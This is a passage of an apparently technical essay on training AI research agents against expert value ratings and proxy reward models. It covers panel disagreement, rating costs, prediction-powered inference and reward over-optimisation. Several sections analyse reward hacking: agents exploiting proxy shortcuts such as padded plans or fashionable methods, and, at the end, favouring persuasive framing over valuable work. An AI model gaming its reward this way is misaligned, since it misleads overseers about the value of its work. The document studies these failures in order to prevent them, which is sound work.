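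The two panels rate the same projects differently, and neither has made a mistake. By choosing the panel, the developers have chosen what the agent will work on. Adding reviewers would not solve this, because even a panel of a thousand would only measure more precisely how common each view is among the people the developers invited.

Averaging the ratings also hides conflict between reviewers. If five reviewers give a project a 5 because they think it will prevent a disaster, and five give it a 1 because they think it will help cause one, it scores 3. A project that all ten consider mediocre gets the same score and therefore the same reward, although the first project urgently needs more thought and the mediocre one can be set aside.

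Because GRPO rescales the differences within each group, it also gives a narrow majority the same effect as a unanimous one. In a group containing only A and B, a lead of 0.6 points produces the same advantages as a unanimous preference for A among the ten reviewers. Repeated over many groups, this trains the agent to propose projects like A nearly every time. Four in ten reviewers would get almost none of the research they consider most important, whereas a human funder with the same panel would probably have split the budget.

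Real panels differ in ways that could produce such effects. Bao and colleagues found that senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI-generated ideas, even though seniority made no difference to how they rated the ideas' quality. Medical researchers were the most receptive, and both they and biologists put more weight on probability than social scientists did. A developer who recruits senior biologists will therefore get a different reward from one who recruits junior social scientists, even if both groups understand the work equally well.

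Developers can check whether a disagreement is about values by asking reviewers to rate a project's expected results separately from its overall score. If two reviewers give similar estimates of what a project would achieve but different overall scores, they probably disagree about what matters. Asking them again a few weeks later also helps, because a reviewer who repeatedly differs from colleagues in the same direction has a stable view, while one whose differences come and go is probably inconsistent. The Spearman-Brown formula counts both kinds of difference as error, so low reliability does not by itself show that reviewers are careless.

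Once developers have identified the camps, they can keep a separate average for each instead of one for the whole panel. The safety or societal part of the reward becomes

$$s = \alpha\,s_1 + (1-\alpha)\,s_2$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the camps' averages and $\alpha$ is the weight on the first. The choice of $\alpha$ is still a value judgement, but outsiders can see it and argue about it, and it no longer depends on who was free to review that week. Developers who do not want one camp's favourite to win every time could instead train on each camp's ratings separately and divide the agent's research time between the results. For projects that one camp considers harmful, they could require a minimum score from both. This gives each camp a veto, so it would also block some work that the other camp considers essential.

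## How many ratings experts can supply

Adding reviewers makes a value rating more reliable, but each reviewer has to read the work. A small panel can handle short research plans if a proxy reward model does most of the scoring. Reviewing finished papers would quickly take more hours than a specialist field could spare.

### The cost in expert hours

Baig and colleagues allowed each reviewer about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so four reviewers spent a combined 40 minutes or so on each. All 135 proposals took about 90 hours of reviewer time.

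A training run needs far more ratings. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton trained a model directly on the scores of their "expert", a stronger language model, and used on the order of 100,000 scored samples. If people rated that many plans at ten minutes each, they would need about 16,700 hours, or about nine person-years at 1,800 hours a year. With four reviewers per plan, the total would be about 37 person-years. The best methods in the same study trained a proxy and needed about a tenth as many expert scores, which would take about one person-year with one reviewer per plan.

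Ten minutes is probably too little. Baig and colleagues' proposals were about 280 words long, while the plans in Ye and Benton's experiment ran to 1,000 words. Baig and colleagues also compared model-written and human proposals of about 500 words, and concluded that their reviewers had needed more time. They suggest elsewhere that a researcher might spend up to 30 minutes on a proposal. A finished paper takes longer because the reviewer also has to check the methods and results. The table assumes four hours per paper, purely for illustration.

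| What reviewers read | Person-years for 100,000 outputs | Person-years for 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Short plan, one reviewer, 10 minutes | 9 | 0.9 |
| Short plan, one reviewer, 30 minutes | 28 | 2.8 |
| Short plan, four reviewers, 10 minutes each | 37 | 3.7 |
| Full paper, one reviewer, 4 hours | 222 | 22 |

Even these figures hold only if developers can use every rating. In TASTE, raters were strongly confident in only about a fifth of the comparisons they made after discussion, and agreement was clearly above chance only for those comparisons. If developers discarded the rest, each usable rating would take about 50 minutes instead of ten.

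### Who would do the rating

Researchers are unlikely to spend a full working year of 1,800 hours rating proposals. A researcher who gave four hours a week for 45 weeks would supply 180 hours. At that rate, rating 10,000 short plans in a year would take about nine researchers and rating 100,000 would take 93, whereas Baig and colleagues recruited ten.

The reviewers earned professional rates, but the research they would otherwise have done is a greater loss than the money. TASTE's reviewers judged proposals as candidates for Anthropic's Fellows Program, where two fellows work on a project for four months, or about 1,200 hours in total. Rating 10,000 plans once therefore takes as much time as between one and two safety projects. That could be worthwhile if the trained agent improves many later projects. Rating 100,000 plans takes as much time as about 14 projects with one reviewer per plan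 and 56 with four, which is hard to justify before anyone has shown that training on value ratings works.

Counting experts also overstates how many confident ratings they can supply. Before Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear in the benchmark, one researcher had supplied 110 of the 166 candidate pairs and four researchers had supplied none. Outside reviewers agreed with this researcher's confident preferences 62% of the time, compared with about 75% for the other researchers' combined. This gives no reason to assume that the most confident reviewer is the most accurate, though 58 comparisons are too few to show that this researcher had worse judgement.

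Keeping a panel together is also difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executives' decisions, notes that new evaluators would produce different numbers and that an organisation gradually loses access to the original experts. A long training run could easily outlast its panel. Developers can prepare by having old and new reviewers score some of the same work before the old ones leave.

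### When agents write more than people can read

AI agents can produce research faster than any of these panels could read it. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle, and expects AI systems eventually to do both the writing and the reviewing. This is an opinion, but the preparation of TASTE shows a similar imbalance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each of 67 questions, 5,360 in all, which Baig and colleagues cut to 135, mainly by using language models. Four reviewers would have needed nearly 3,600 hours to rate all 5,360 the way they rated the final set. Nobody knows whether the models discarded proposals that experts would have preferred.

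Human review has already fallen behind AI-assisted work at one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there after the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

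The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment doubled. If the same thing happened with value ratings, an overloaded panel would still score every project, but more of the scores would come from a quick glance.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which suggests that quality did not collapse. However, the study covers one company, and these measures miss many kinds of defect. Automated tests and user complaints can also expose bad code, but a careless rating of safety value may never be checked again. Developers should therefore limit how many projects they send to each reviewer and leave the rest unrated, because a missing rating does less harm than a hasty one that looks like a considered judgement.

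### Many outputs rated once, or a few rated several times

Suppose developers can collect at most $N$ ratings. They could get one rating for each of $N$ outputs, or have $k$ reviewers rate each of $N/k$ outputs. The first option is usually better for training a proxy.

Let $u$ be the variance in real value that the proxy cannot explain, and $e$ the variance of one reviewer's random error. In a simple statistical model, the squared error in what the proxy learns is proportional to

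$$\frac{u + e/k}{N/k} = \frac{ku + e}{N}$$

which is smallest when $k$ is 1. If $u$ is 0.15 and $e$ is 0.7, the numerator is 0.85 with one reviewer per output and 1.30 with four. Developers who use four reviewers would need 53% more ratings to train an equally good proxy. The proxy averages out reviewers' errors across similar outputs, and new outputs also teach it something about a wider range of research.

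This assumes that outputs are nearly free, as short plans are. If producing an output costs $c$ times as much as rating it, the best number of reviewers is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c\,e}{u}}$$

or 1 if the formula gives less. With the same numbers, a project whose experiments cost as much as ten ratings deserves about seven reviewers. Even with cheap outputs, it makes sense to have two people rate a small random share of them, since otherwise developers cannot measure the panel's reliability.

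The answer changes when the aim is to pick the best finished project. The table shows four ways to allocate 40 ratings, assuming that one reviewer's reliability is 0.3 and that both values and errors are normally distributed. The last two columns are in standard deviations of real value.

| Projects | Reviewers each | Real lead of the top-scoring project | Remaining uncertainty about its value |
|---|---|---|---|
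| 40 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Two to four reviewers per project select the best winner on average. But other projects' scores help little in deciding whether one particular project is safe to publish, and ten reviewers leave about half as much uncertainty as one. A sensible compromise is to rate many projects once or twice, then send only the finalists to a larger panel.

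Several reviewers are also more likely than one to find a serious flaw. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The points raised by two human reviewers overlapped by only 3.4%, and those raised by a human and an AI reviewer by 5.1%, so a model can add an inexpensive extra perspective to a final review. Adding several models helps less, because AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another much more than human reviewers' did.

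Developers also have to choose which outputs to rate. Ye and Benton found that targeting outputs on which the proxy was inconsistent or mistaken worked no better than choosing at random, even though random choice uses some ratings on outputs that the proxy probably scores correctly. Random choice also makes the rated outputs representative of the rest.

Developers may want experts to rate some outputs, such as suspected hazards, more often than others. They can correct for this uneven sampling if they record each output's chance of selection. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 projects as possibly harmful. Experts read all 50 and a random 50 of the remaining 950, and find 20 harmful projects in the flagged group and 1 in the random sample. Each project in the random sample represents 19, so the estimate is 20 + 19 = 39 harmful projects, or 3.9%. Dividing the 21 harmful projects found by the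 100 read would give 21%. The 3.9% estimate is still rough, because one project in the random sample accounts for nearly half of it.

### Correcting a model's average score

Developers need only an average rating for some decisions, such as judging whether a new version of the agent does more valuable work than the old one or whether its projects meet a minimum standard. A model can score every output at little expense, but the average of its scores may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that uses a few human ratings to correct that average.

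Let $f$ be the model's score and $y$ the expert's. Experts rate a random sample of $n$ outputs, and the model scores those as well as $N$ others. The simplest version of the estimate, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) presents it, is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated}} (y - f)$$

The first term is the model's average on the unrated outputs, and the second is its average error on the rated ones.

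Suppose the model gives 1,000 unrated projects an average of 3.6. Experts rate 50 more and give them an average of 2.9, while the model gives the same 50 an average of 3.5. The model's scores are therefore 0.6 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate for the 1,000 projects is 3.0. This is slightly higher than the experts' 2.9 because the model's scores suggest that the 50 projects happened to be a little worse than the others.

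The estimate remains unbiased however bad the model is, but a bad model can make it imprecise. If human and model scores both have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.7, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.22, against ±0.28 for the 50 human ratings alone. If the correlation is only 0.3, the margin grows to ±0.33, and developers would have done better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight $\lambda$ on the model's scores:

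$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated}} (y - \lambda f), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

A weight of 0 leaves the model out. With the best weight, $\lambda^*$, the margins become ±0.20 for the better model and ±0.27 for the worse one. Without a model, experts would need to supply 94 ratings to reach ±0.20.

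*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule for how many human ratings a model can save when there are many unrated outputs. The share saved is about $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the experts'. By this rule, current models would save little on safety research. The highest correlations in TASTE were 0.23 for models' judgements of importance and 0.51 for novelty, which would save about 5% and 26% of the ratings.

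Squaring the correlation also removes its sign, so a judge that is reliably wrong can be useful. The strongest negative correlation in TASTE, −0.42 for models' judgements of feasibility, would save about 18%.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, for the newest systems, corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller than this theoretical maximum.

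The clearest practical test comes from machine translation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, hid most of the human scores for a set of translations and tried to estimate the difference in quality between pairs of translation systems. With one language model as the only judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. Translation is easier to judge than the value of research, so the size of the saving in human scores may not carry over to research.

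Gao and colleagues also found that comparisons of two systems are nearly always more precise when both work on the same inputs. Using different inputs raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Experts who compare two versions of a research agent should therefore rate both versions' answers to the same tasks.

The method has two conditions that developers could easily break. First, it needs enough human ratings, because its formulas become unreliable with very few. The power analysis found noticeable errors below 20. Second, the model must not have been trained on the ratings that developers use to correct it, or its errors on them will be smaller than its errors elsewhere. If ratings are too scarce to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a way to use all of them for both training and correction.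 Developers divide the ratings into parts, train a model on all but one, measure its errors on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

Prediction-powered inference cannot correct the reward for an individual project. In the example, it would subtract 0.6 from every score, which would leave the advantages unchanged. It is useful during training for checking whether the experts' average score is rising along with the proxy's. Each check needs new ratings, because training changes the agent's work and with it the model's errors. Ye and Benton used about 100 expert scores per check in their experiments with prompted proxies. At ten minutes per score, human reviewers would need about 17 hours for each check.

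### Fatigue, specialisms and less expert raters

A reviewer in TASTE read 15 proposals, or about 4,200 words, in each 90-minute scoring session. People probably become less careful during such a session, but the evidence is indirect. He et al. measured workload rather than tiredness, and reviewers may approve code without comment because they trust it, not because they are tired.

Fatigue distorts the reward if it affects some outputs more than others. If every reviewer reads the outputs in the same order, the last ones always get the least attention. If each reviewer sees them in a different random order, the effect becomes random error, which averages out. A tired reviewer may also give everything a middling score, which would weaken the safety term. Developers can check for this by comparing the spread of scores at the start and end of sessions.

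Narrow specialisms reduce the supply further. TASTE's instructions allowed researchers to skip questions outside their expertise, but Baig and colleagues found that some still judged work in areas they did not know well. Suppose ten researchers each give 180 hours a year and divide evenly into five specialisms. Each specialism has two people and 360 hours, enough for 2,160 ten-minute ratings. Spare time in one specialism cannot cover a shortage in another, and no project can have more than two specialist reviewers. Developers could ask one or two specialists whether a project would work and ask a wider group how much its success would matter.

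Less expert raters could relieve the shortage if their errors are mostly random. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives

$$\frac{R_k}{1-R_k} = k\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

so ratings add up in units of $r/(1-r)$. An expert with a reliability of 0.3 contributes 0.43 per rating, and a student with a reliability of 0.15 contributes 0.18. About 2.4 students can then replace one expert, which saves money if an hour of a student's time costs less than 41% of an expert's.

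This calculation does not hold if the students share a bias, for example toward confident writing. TASTE also does not show how much experience a reviewer needs, because its researchers had at most four years in the field and Baig and colleagues did not compare them with a more senior group.

People with less expertise are a safer choice for checks with a clear answer. They could search for earlier work and mark passages that are confusing or easy to misread, which together caused about a third of the disagreements in TASTE. They could also replace the model in prediction-powered inference by rating large numbers of outputs, since the method works with scores from any source. If students rated 1,050 projects and experts rated a random 50 of them, the correction would remove even a bias that all the students shared from the average score. It would not remove that bias from the ranking of individual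 projects, so developers should use the students' scores as the reward only after experts have checked which kinds of work the students overrate.

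## Training a model to stand in for the reviewers

Experts can rate only a fraction of an agent's outputs, so most of the value ratings have to come from a proxy reward model. The agent then trains on the proxy's predictions, including the wrong ones.

### The training loop

Developers usually start from a language model that can already read research, and then repeat five steps:

1. The agent writes a batch of outputs, and experts rate them.
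2. Developers fit the proxy to the ratings.
3. The agent trains against the proxy's scores.
4. Every so often, experts rate a small sample of the agent's latest work. Training continues until their scores start to fall.
5. Developers return to the last good version of the agent, collect fresh ratings of its work, refit the proxy and resume training.

The expert checks are necessary because the proxy's scores can keep rising after the work starts getting worse. Suppose the proxy gives the agent's work an average of 60 after 100 training steps, 70 after 200 and 78 after 300, while experts give it 55, 61 and 57. Over-optimisation began around step 200. Developers who saw only the proxy's scores would keep the version from step 300, although the one from step 200 is better.

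### Fitting the proxy to comparisons

The usual method of fitting a proxy uses pairs of outputs and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If the proxy gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The loss, which training tries to make small, is $-\ln P$ for whichever output the reviewer actually preferred.

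Suppose the proxy scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.6 corresponds to a 65% chance that the reviewer prefers A. If the reviewer preferred A, the loss is 0.44, and training widens the gap a little. If the reviewer preferred B, the loss is 1.04, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction almost twice as strongly.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. This doesn't matter if the program only compares outputs within a group. But a rule with a minimum score needs a meaningful zero, and a proxy fitted only to comparisons doesn't show whether the better of two projects is useful or merely less harmful.

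The gap also reflects how often reviewers agree, which is different from how much better one output is. If 70% of reviewers prefer A, the loss is smallest at a gap of 0.85. If all of them prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whether A is worth slightly more than B or a thousand times as much. Developers who have numerical ratings can restore some of this information by subtracting a margin from the gap before computing the loss. With a margin of 1, the correct prediction in the example has a loss of 0.91 instead of 0.44, so training pushes the scores of A and B further apart. Bao and colleagues used a margin that grows with the difference in ratings, while Gu and colleagues fitted their proxies to the researchers' numerical ratings and rankings together.

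### What happens when training goes on too long

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures an effect that researchers had often noticed, in which optimising a chatbot too hard against a reward model can make its replies worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" judge in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. As they optimised chatbots against a proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

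They described the curve in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Let $d$ be its square root. If the system writes many replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5, and at $d=10$ all the improvement is gone. The team chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 replies, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\ln d$ in place of the second $d$.

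Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original model, one of the two ways GRPO limits changes to the model, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score is the real value plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point from the proxy brings half a point of real value on average, so the real value rises more slowly than the proxy's score but does not fall. For it to fall, either the noise must not fit these assumptions or the proxy must have errors that become more common as training proceeds.

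The problem also occurs without a separate proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on stored preferences, such as DPO, follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much real improvement $M$ comparisons can support if the agent may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point. The improvement grows roughly as

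$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

If it were exactly proportional to this, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would add only 15%. Once $K$ reaches about $\ln M$, further training brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising $K$ by at most about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, even when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. They left tests with human preferences to future work. Their theory also assumes that values follow a normal distribution. If a few research projects are worth hundreds of ordinary ones, extra ratings that help find them could be worth much more than the formula implies.

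### A trial on alignment research

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* comes closest to testing the whole loop on safety research. Ye and Benton gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, about 300 proposals for alignment projects from two research fellowships, and kept about 60 more for testing. For each proposal, Haiku had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly, and the experiment small enough for one researcher to finish in about a week.

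A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, replaced the human expert. It wrote a detailed report on each plan, then scored the plan from 0 to 100. A score of 0 meant a plan by an uninformed outsider, 50 a plan by a median alignment researcher, and 100 a plan by a world-class researcher. Training Haiku directly on these scores improved its plans by 18 points. Ye and Benton treated those 18 points as the possible gain and measured how much of it a cheaper reward could recover.

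| Source of the reward | Share of the possible gain | Expert scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 itself | 100% | On the order of 100,000 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus's grading instructions | 39% | Only for checks |
| Haiku 4.5 with rubrics based on Opus's reviews | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned on Opus's reviews | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Using Haiku to grade plans, without training it on Opus's judgements, recovered 39% of the gain, or about 7 points. A modern language model can evidently judge plans to some extent without such training, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies needed thousands of comparisons to do better than chance. But the result still depended on Opus, the expert, because Ye and Benton had it score the plans every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the score fell.

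A strong model compared Opus's reviews with Haiku's and wrote rubrics, or marking instructions, to bring Haiku closer to Opus. Ye and Benton generated ten rubrics and used the three that agreed best with Opus. Later rounds added little, and the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Showing Haiku examples of Opus's reviews also helped little.

Fine-tuning the proxy worked far better than changing its instructions. Haiku learned from 3,000 of Opus's reviews before training began and from 1,500 new ones after every 250 steps. This recovered the full gain, and using twice as many reviews did no better. The result comes from only one or two runs, and Ye and Benton saw considerable variation between runs of the same method.

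### Why a written review teaches more than a number

Ye and Benton compared written reviews with bare scores in a second task, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In every round, training against a proxy that had learned only to predict the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps. A proxy trained on the same number of complete reviews remained useful for much longer and recovered the full gain. In a smaller experiment, proxies trained on the written comments alone did as well as those trained on both comments and scores.

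A score doesn't show the reasons for it. A plan might get 40 out of 100 because of a missing control group, an impossible budget or a trivial question. A proxy trained on scores without written reviews has to infer the reason by comparing many plans, and it may instead learn something irrelevant that low-scoring plans happen to share, such as being short. If the review mentions the missing control group, the proxy can learn to check every plan for a control group.

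However, the comparison changed two things at once. The score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the other wrote an assessment first, and that extra reasoning may explain some of its advantage. The choice of stories to review mattered less than chance, since two rubrics written from the same reviews differed more in quality than the selection methods did.

Reviewers of research should therefore explain their scores in writing. Nobody has shown how much they need to write, and a person with ten minutes per plan cannot write reports as long as Opus's.

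### What a model in the expert's place leaves untested

In the story task, Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100, and Ye and Benton's proxies only had to learn this one model's judgement. Human reviewers are much less consistent. They get tired, their priorities can change between rounds, and people on the same panel want different things. An equally good proxy would probably need more ratings if they came from humans.

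Haiku and Opus also come from the same company, so they may already rate research similarly. This could explain why untrained Haiku did so well as a proxy. In the story task, where the proxy and the expert came from different companies, the untrained proxy recovered only 8% of the gain. The tasks and models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but human experts may be harder for a model to imitate than a larger model of the same family.

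Full recovery means that Haiku learned to write plans that Opus 4.5 rates highly. Human experts might not have seen the same improvement, since even the best model in TASTE matched safety researchers' preferences only 60% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, and people had already chosen the research questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a proxy can learn which safety problems deserve attention, which is the main thing a value rating would add.

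### A proxy trained on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues used human ratings from their survey of scientists about AI-generated hypotheses. They ranked each scientist's hypotheses and trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on pairs of neighbours in each ranking. When they used all possible pairs instead, the model memorised them, and its accuracy was about 90% on the training pairs but below 60% on new ones.

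On new pairs of biology hypotheses, the finished model agreed with the scientist's ratings about which was more novel 69% of the time, which was more feasible 62% of the time, and which was more likely to be true 67% of the time. The best general-purpose reward model scored between 49% and 55% on these three measures. Bao and colleagues compare their results with the 61% agreement between peer reviewers at conferences and conclude that their model exceeds a realistic human standard.

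That conclusion needs care because the 61% comes from a different dataset. It measures agreement between different people judging whole conference submissions, whereas each pair of hypotheses was rated by one scientist, who scored several short ideas at one sitting and was probably more consistent. A model can also match reviewers more often than they match one another without having better judgment, because it learns from many people and averages out their errors. If the scientists were as noisy as the conference reviewers and their errors were independent, even a perfect judge would match only about 73% of their preferences.

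At 62 to 69% accuracy, the model is useful for drawing up a shortlist, and it should also be good enough to guide the first few training steps. If scores follow a normal distribution, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 to 0.56 between the model's scores and a scientist's. Picking the idea the model scores highest out of eight would then raise the expected rating by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations over a random choice.

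A proxy model's high accuracy on today's outputs does not justify long training against it, because accuracy can be high despite an error that training will make common. Suppose the proxy overrates plans padded with dozens of unnecessary baselines, and 2% of the agent's plans are padded this way. Only about 4% of random pairs contain one padded plan and one normal plan, so the error can lower accuracy by at most about 4 points. If training raises the share of padded plans to half, the error affects half of all pairs.

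Ye and Benton found this pattern in the story task. Proxies from different rounds agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the untrained model. But when they trained new agents from scratch, the second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gain, while the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the untrained model's stories, did not. They also tried to use the agreement between proxy and expert to predict how the expert's score would change, but this method usually predicted an improvement, even when the score was falling.

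### Learning one researcher's taste

Other recent work trains proxies on individuals, which could preserve disagreements that a single proxy for the whole panel would average out. Gu and colleagues tested how well each proxy predicted other people's preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, that each proxy put in the right order. The researchers being modeled preferred different ideas.

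| Preferences to predict | Proxy for researcher 1 | Proxy for researcher 2 | Proxy for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own proxy did best, but the other researcher's was nearly as good. Most of what the proxies learned was therefore common to both people. The proxy trained on Haiku's ratings was close to chance, which is a warning to anyone who plans to use a model in place of human raters. (It also read a literature review, which the human-trained proxies did not, so the comparison isn't exact.)

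Predicted taste was a poor reward by itself. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the researcher, and a separate model deducted points for faults such as invented research gaps and impractical studies. Terra chose the complete system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a system that lacked this quality check, and in 51 of 76 with one that lacked the taste proxy.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn a person's taste from just 15 comparisons. They scored each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and fitted a shared set of weights. They then adjusted the weights for each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms and added rules for exceptions. For example, if proposal A leads by 2 points on novelty and B by 3 on generality, someone who weights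 novelty at 0.7 and generality at 0.3 prefers A by 0.5, while someone who weights them at 0.4 and 0.6 prefers B by 1.0.

On ten further pairs per researcher, the full method scored 0.693 on a measure that gives more weight to confident preferences and requires the same answer when the two proposals swap places. The shared model without personal adjustment scored 0.680, a difference of about one pair out of the 70 in total. The shared model alone also did better than all eight rival personalisation methods, which scored between 0.42 and 0.64.

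Differences between researchers may matter more than the average suggests. Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and the full method predicted more of these choices than adjusting the weights alone did. Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers explore proposals with the system. When its ranking conflicted with that of a language model given the same history, the researchers engaged more with the system's choice in 68% of cases, excluding ties.

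For value ratings, this approach would suit a panel with distinct camps. Developers could fit one shared proxy and adjust it for each camp with a few comparisons. But a proxy fitted closely to one person's taste also preserves that person's prejudices, so personal proxies are poorly suited to estimating the benefit to people at large.

### Errors a proxy copies and errors it adds

A proxy learns reviewers' mistakes if the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study preferred hypotheses like their own. If safety reviewers habitually overrate novelty and neglect importance, the proxy will too. Random mistakes mostly average out, but a proxy trained on too few ratings can memorise them, as Bao and colleagues' first model did.

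The proxy also adds its own errors. It may use an easy feature as a shortcut. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models rely more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in that study did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse, possibly because the models learned other shortcuts.

The agent can learn to exploit these added errors during training, just as it can learn to exploit reviewers' shared biases. If the proxy overrates every plan that mentions a fashionable method, the agent gets extra reward each time it proposes one, and such plans soon become common.

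A proxy can also stop separating better outputs from worse ones. In some of Ye and Benton's later rounds with rubrics, the proxy gave nearly all the stories close to the highest possible score, which leaves little signal for GRPO to train on.

### Refitting the proxy as the agent changes

Each round of training moves the agent towards outputs that were rare or absent among those the experts rated. The proxy has to extrapolate to score these outputs, and training favours the ones it scores too high. Retraining the proxy on new expert ratings of these outputs can correct the errors.

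Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, refitted the reward model over four rounds, using small chatbots and a larger model as the judge. After one round, long training drove the judge's score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the chatbot had moved just as far from its starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

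Proxies trained on the ratings from all rounds did better than those trained on only the newest ratings or on a fixed-size sample. Restarting the agent from its original version each round was the safest choice, because agents that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better proxy. Ye and Benton had the same difficulty, so developers should save earlier versions of the agent and go back to one as soon as expert scores fall.

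Reviewers can become more or less generous over time, so pooling their old and new ratings is harder than it was for Wolf and colleagues, whose judge's standards were fixed. Developers can keep this drift out of the proxy by comparing only outputs that the same reviewer rated in the same session.

This does not help when reviewers change their minds about what matters. Bao and colleagues argue that a model can learn scientists' current taste, but that how a field revises its standards is much harder to capture. When a safety panel's priorities change, a proxy trained on the full archive of ratings would keep rewarding the old priorities, so developers will have to discard some old ratings or ask experts to score the same work again.

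## Why the reward can favour persuasive framing over valuable work

Reviewers and proxies score a write-up, so an agent can raise its reward by doing more valuable research or by making the same research sound more valuable, and training favours whichever is easier.

### When a rewrite beats an experiment

Let $v$ be an output's real value and $f$ the persuasiveness of its framing. The reviewers' score is

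$$s = a\,v + b\,f + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the effects on the score of one extra unit of value or framing, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.3, so reviewers respond more than three times as strongly to value as to framing. The agent has time for one more piece of work. Another experiment would add 0.2 to the value and raise the score by 0.2. For the same effort, a rewritten introduction would add 1.0 to the framing and raise the score by 0.3. The rewrite earns more, although it adds nothing to the value of the research.

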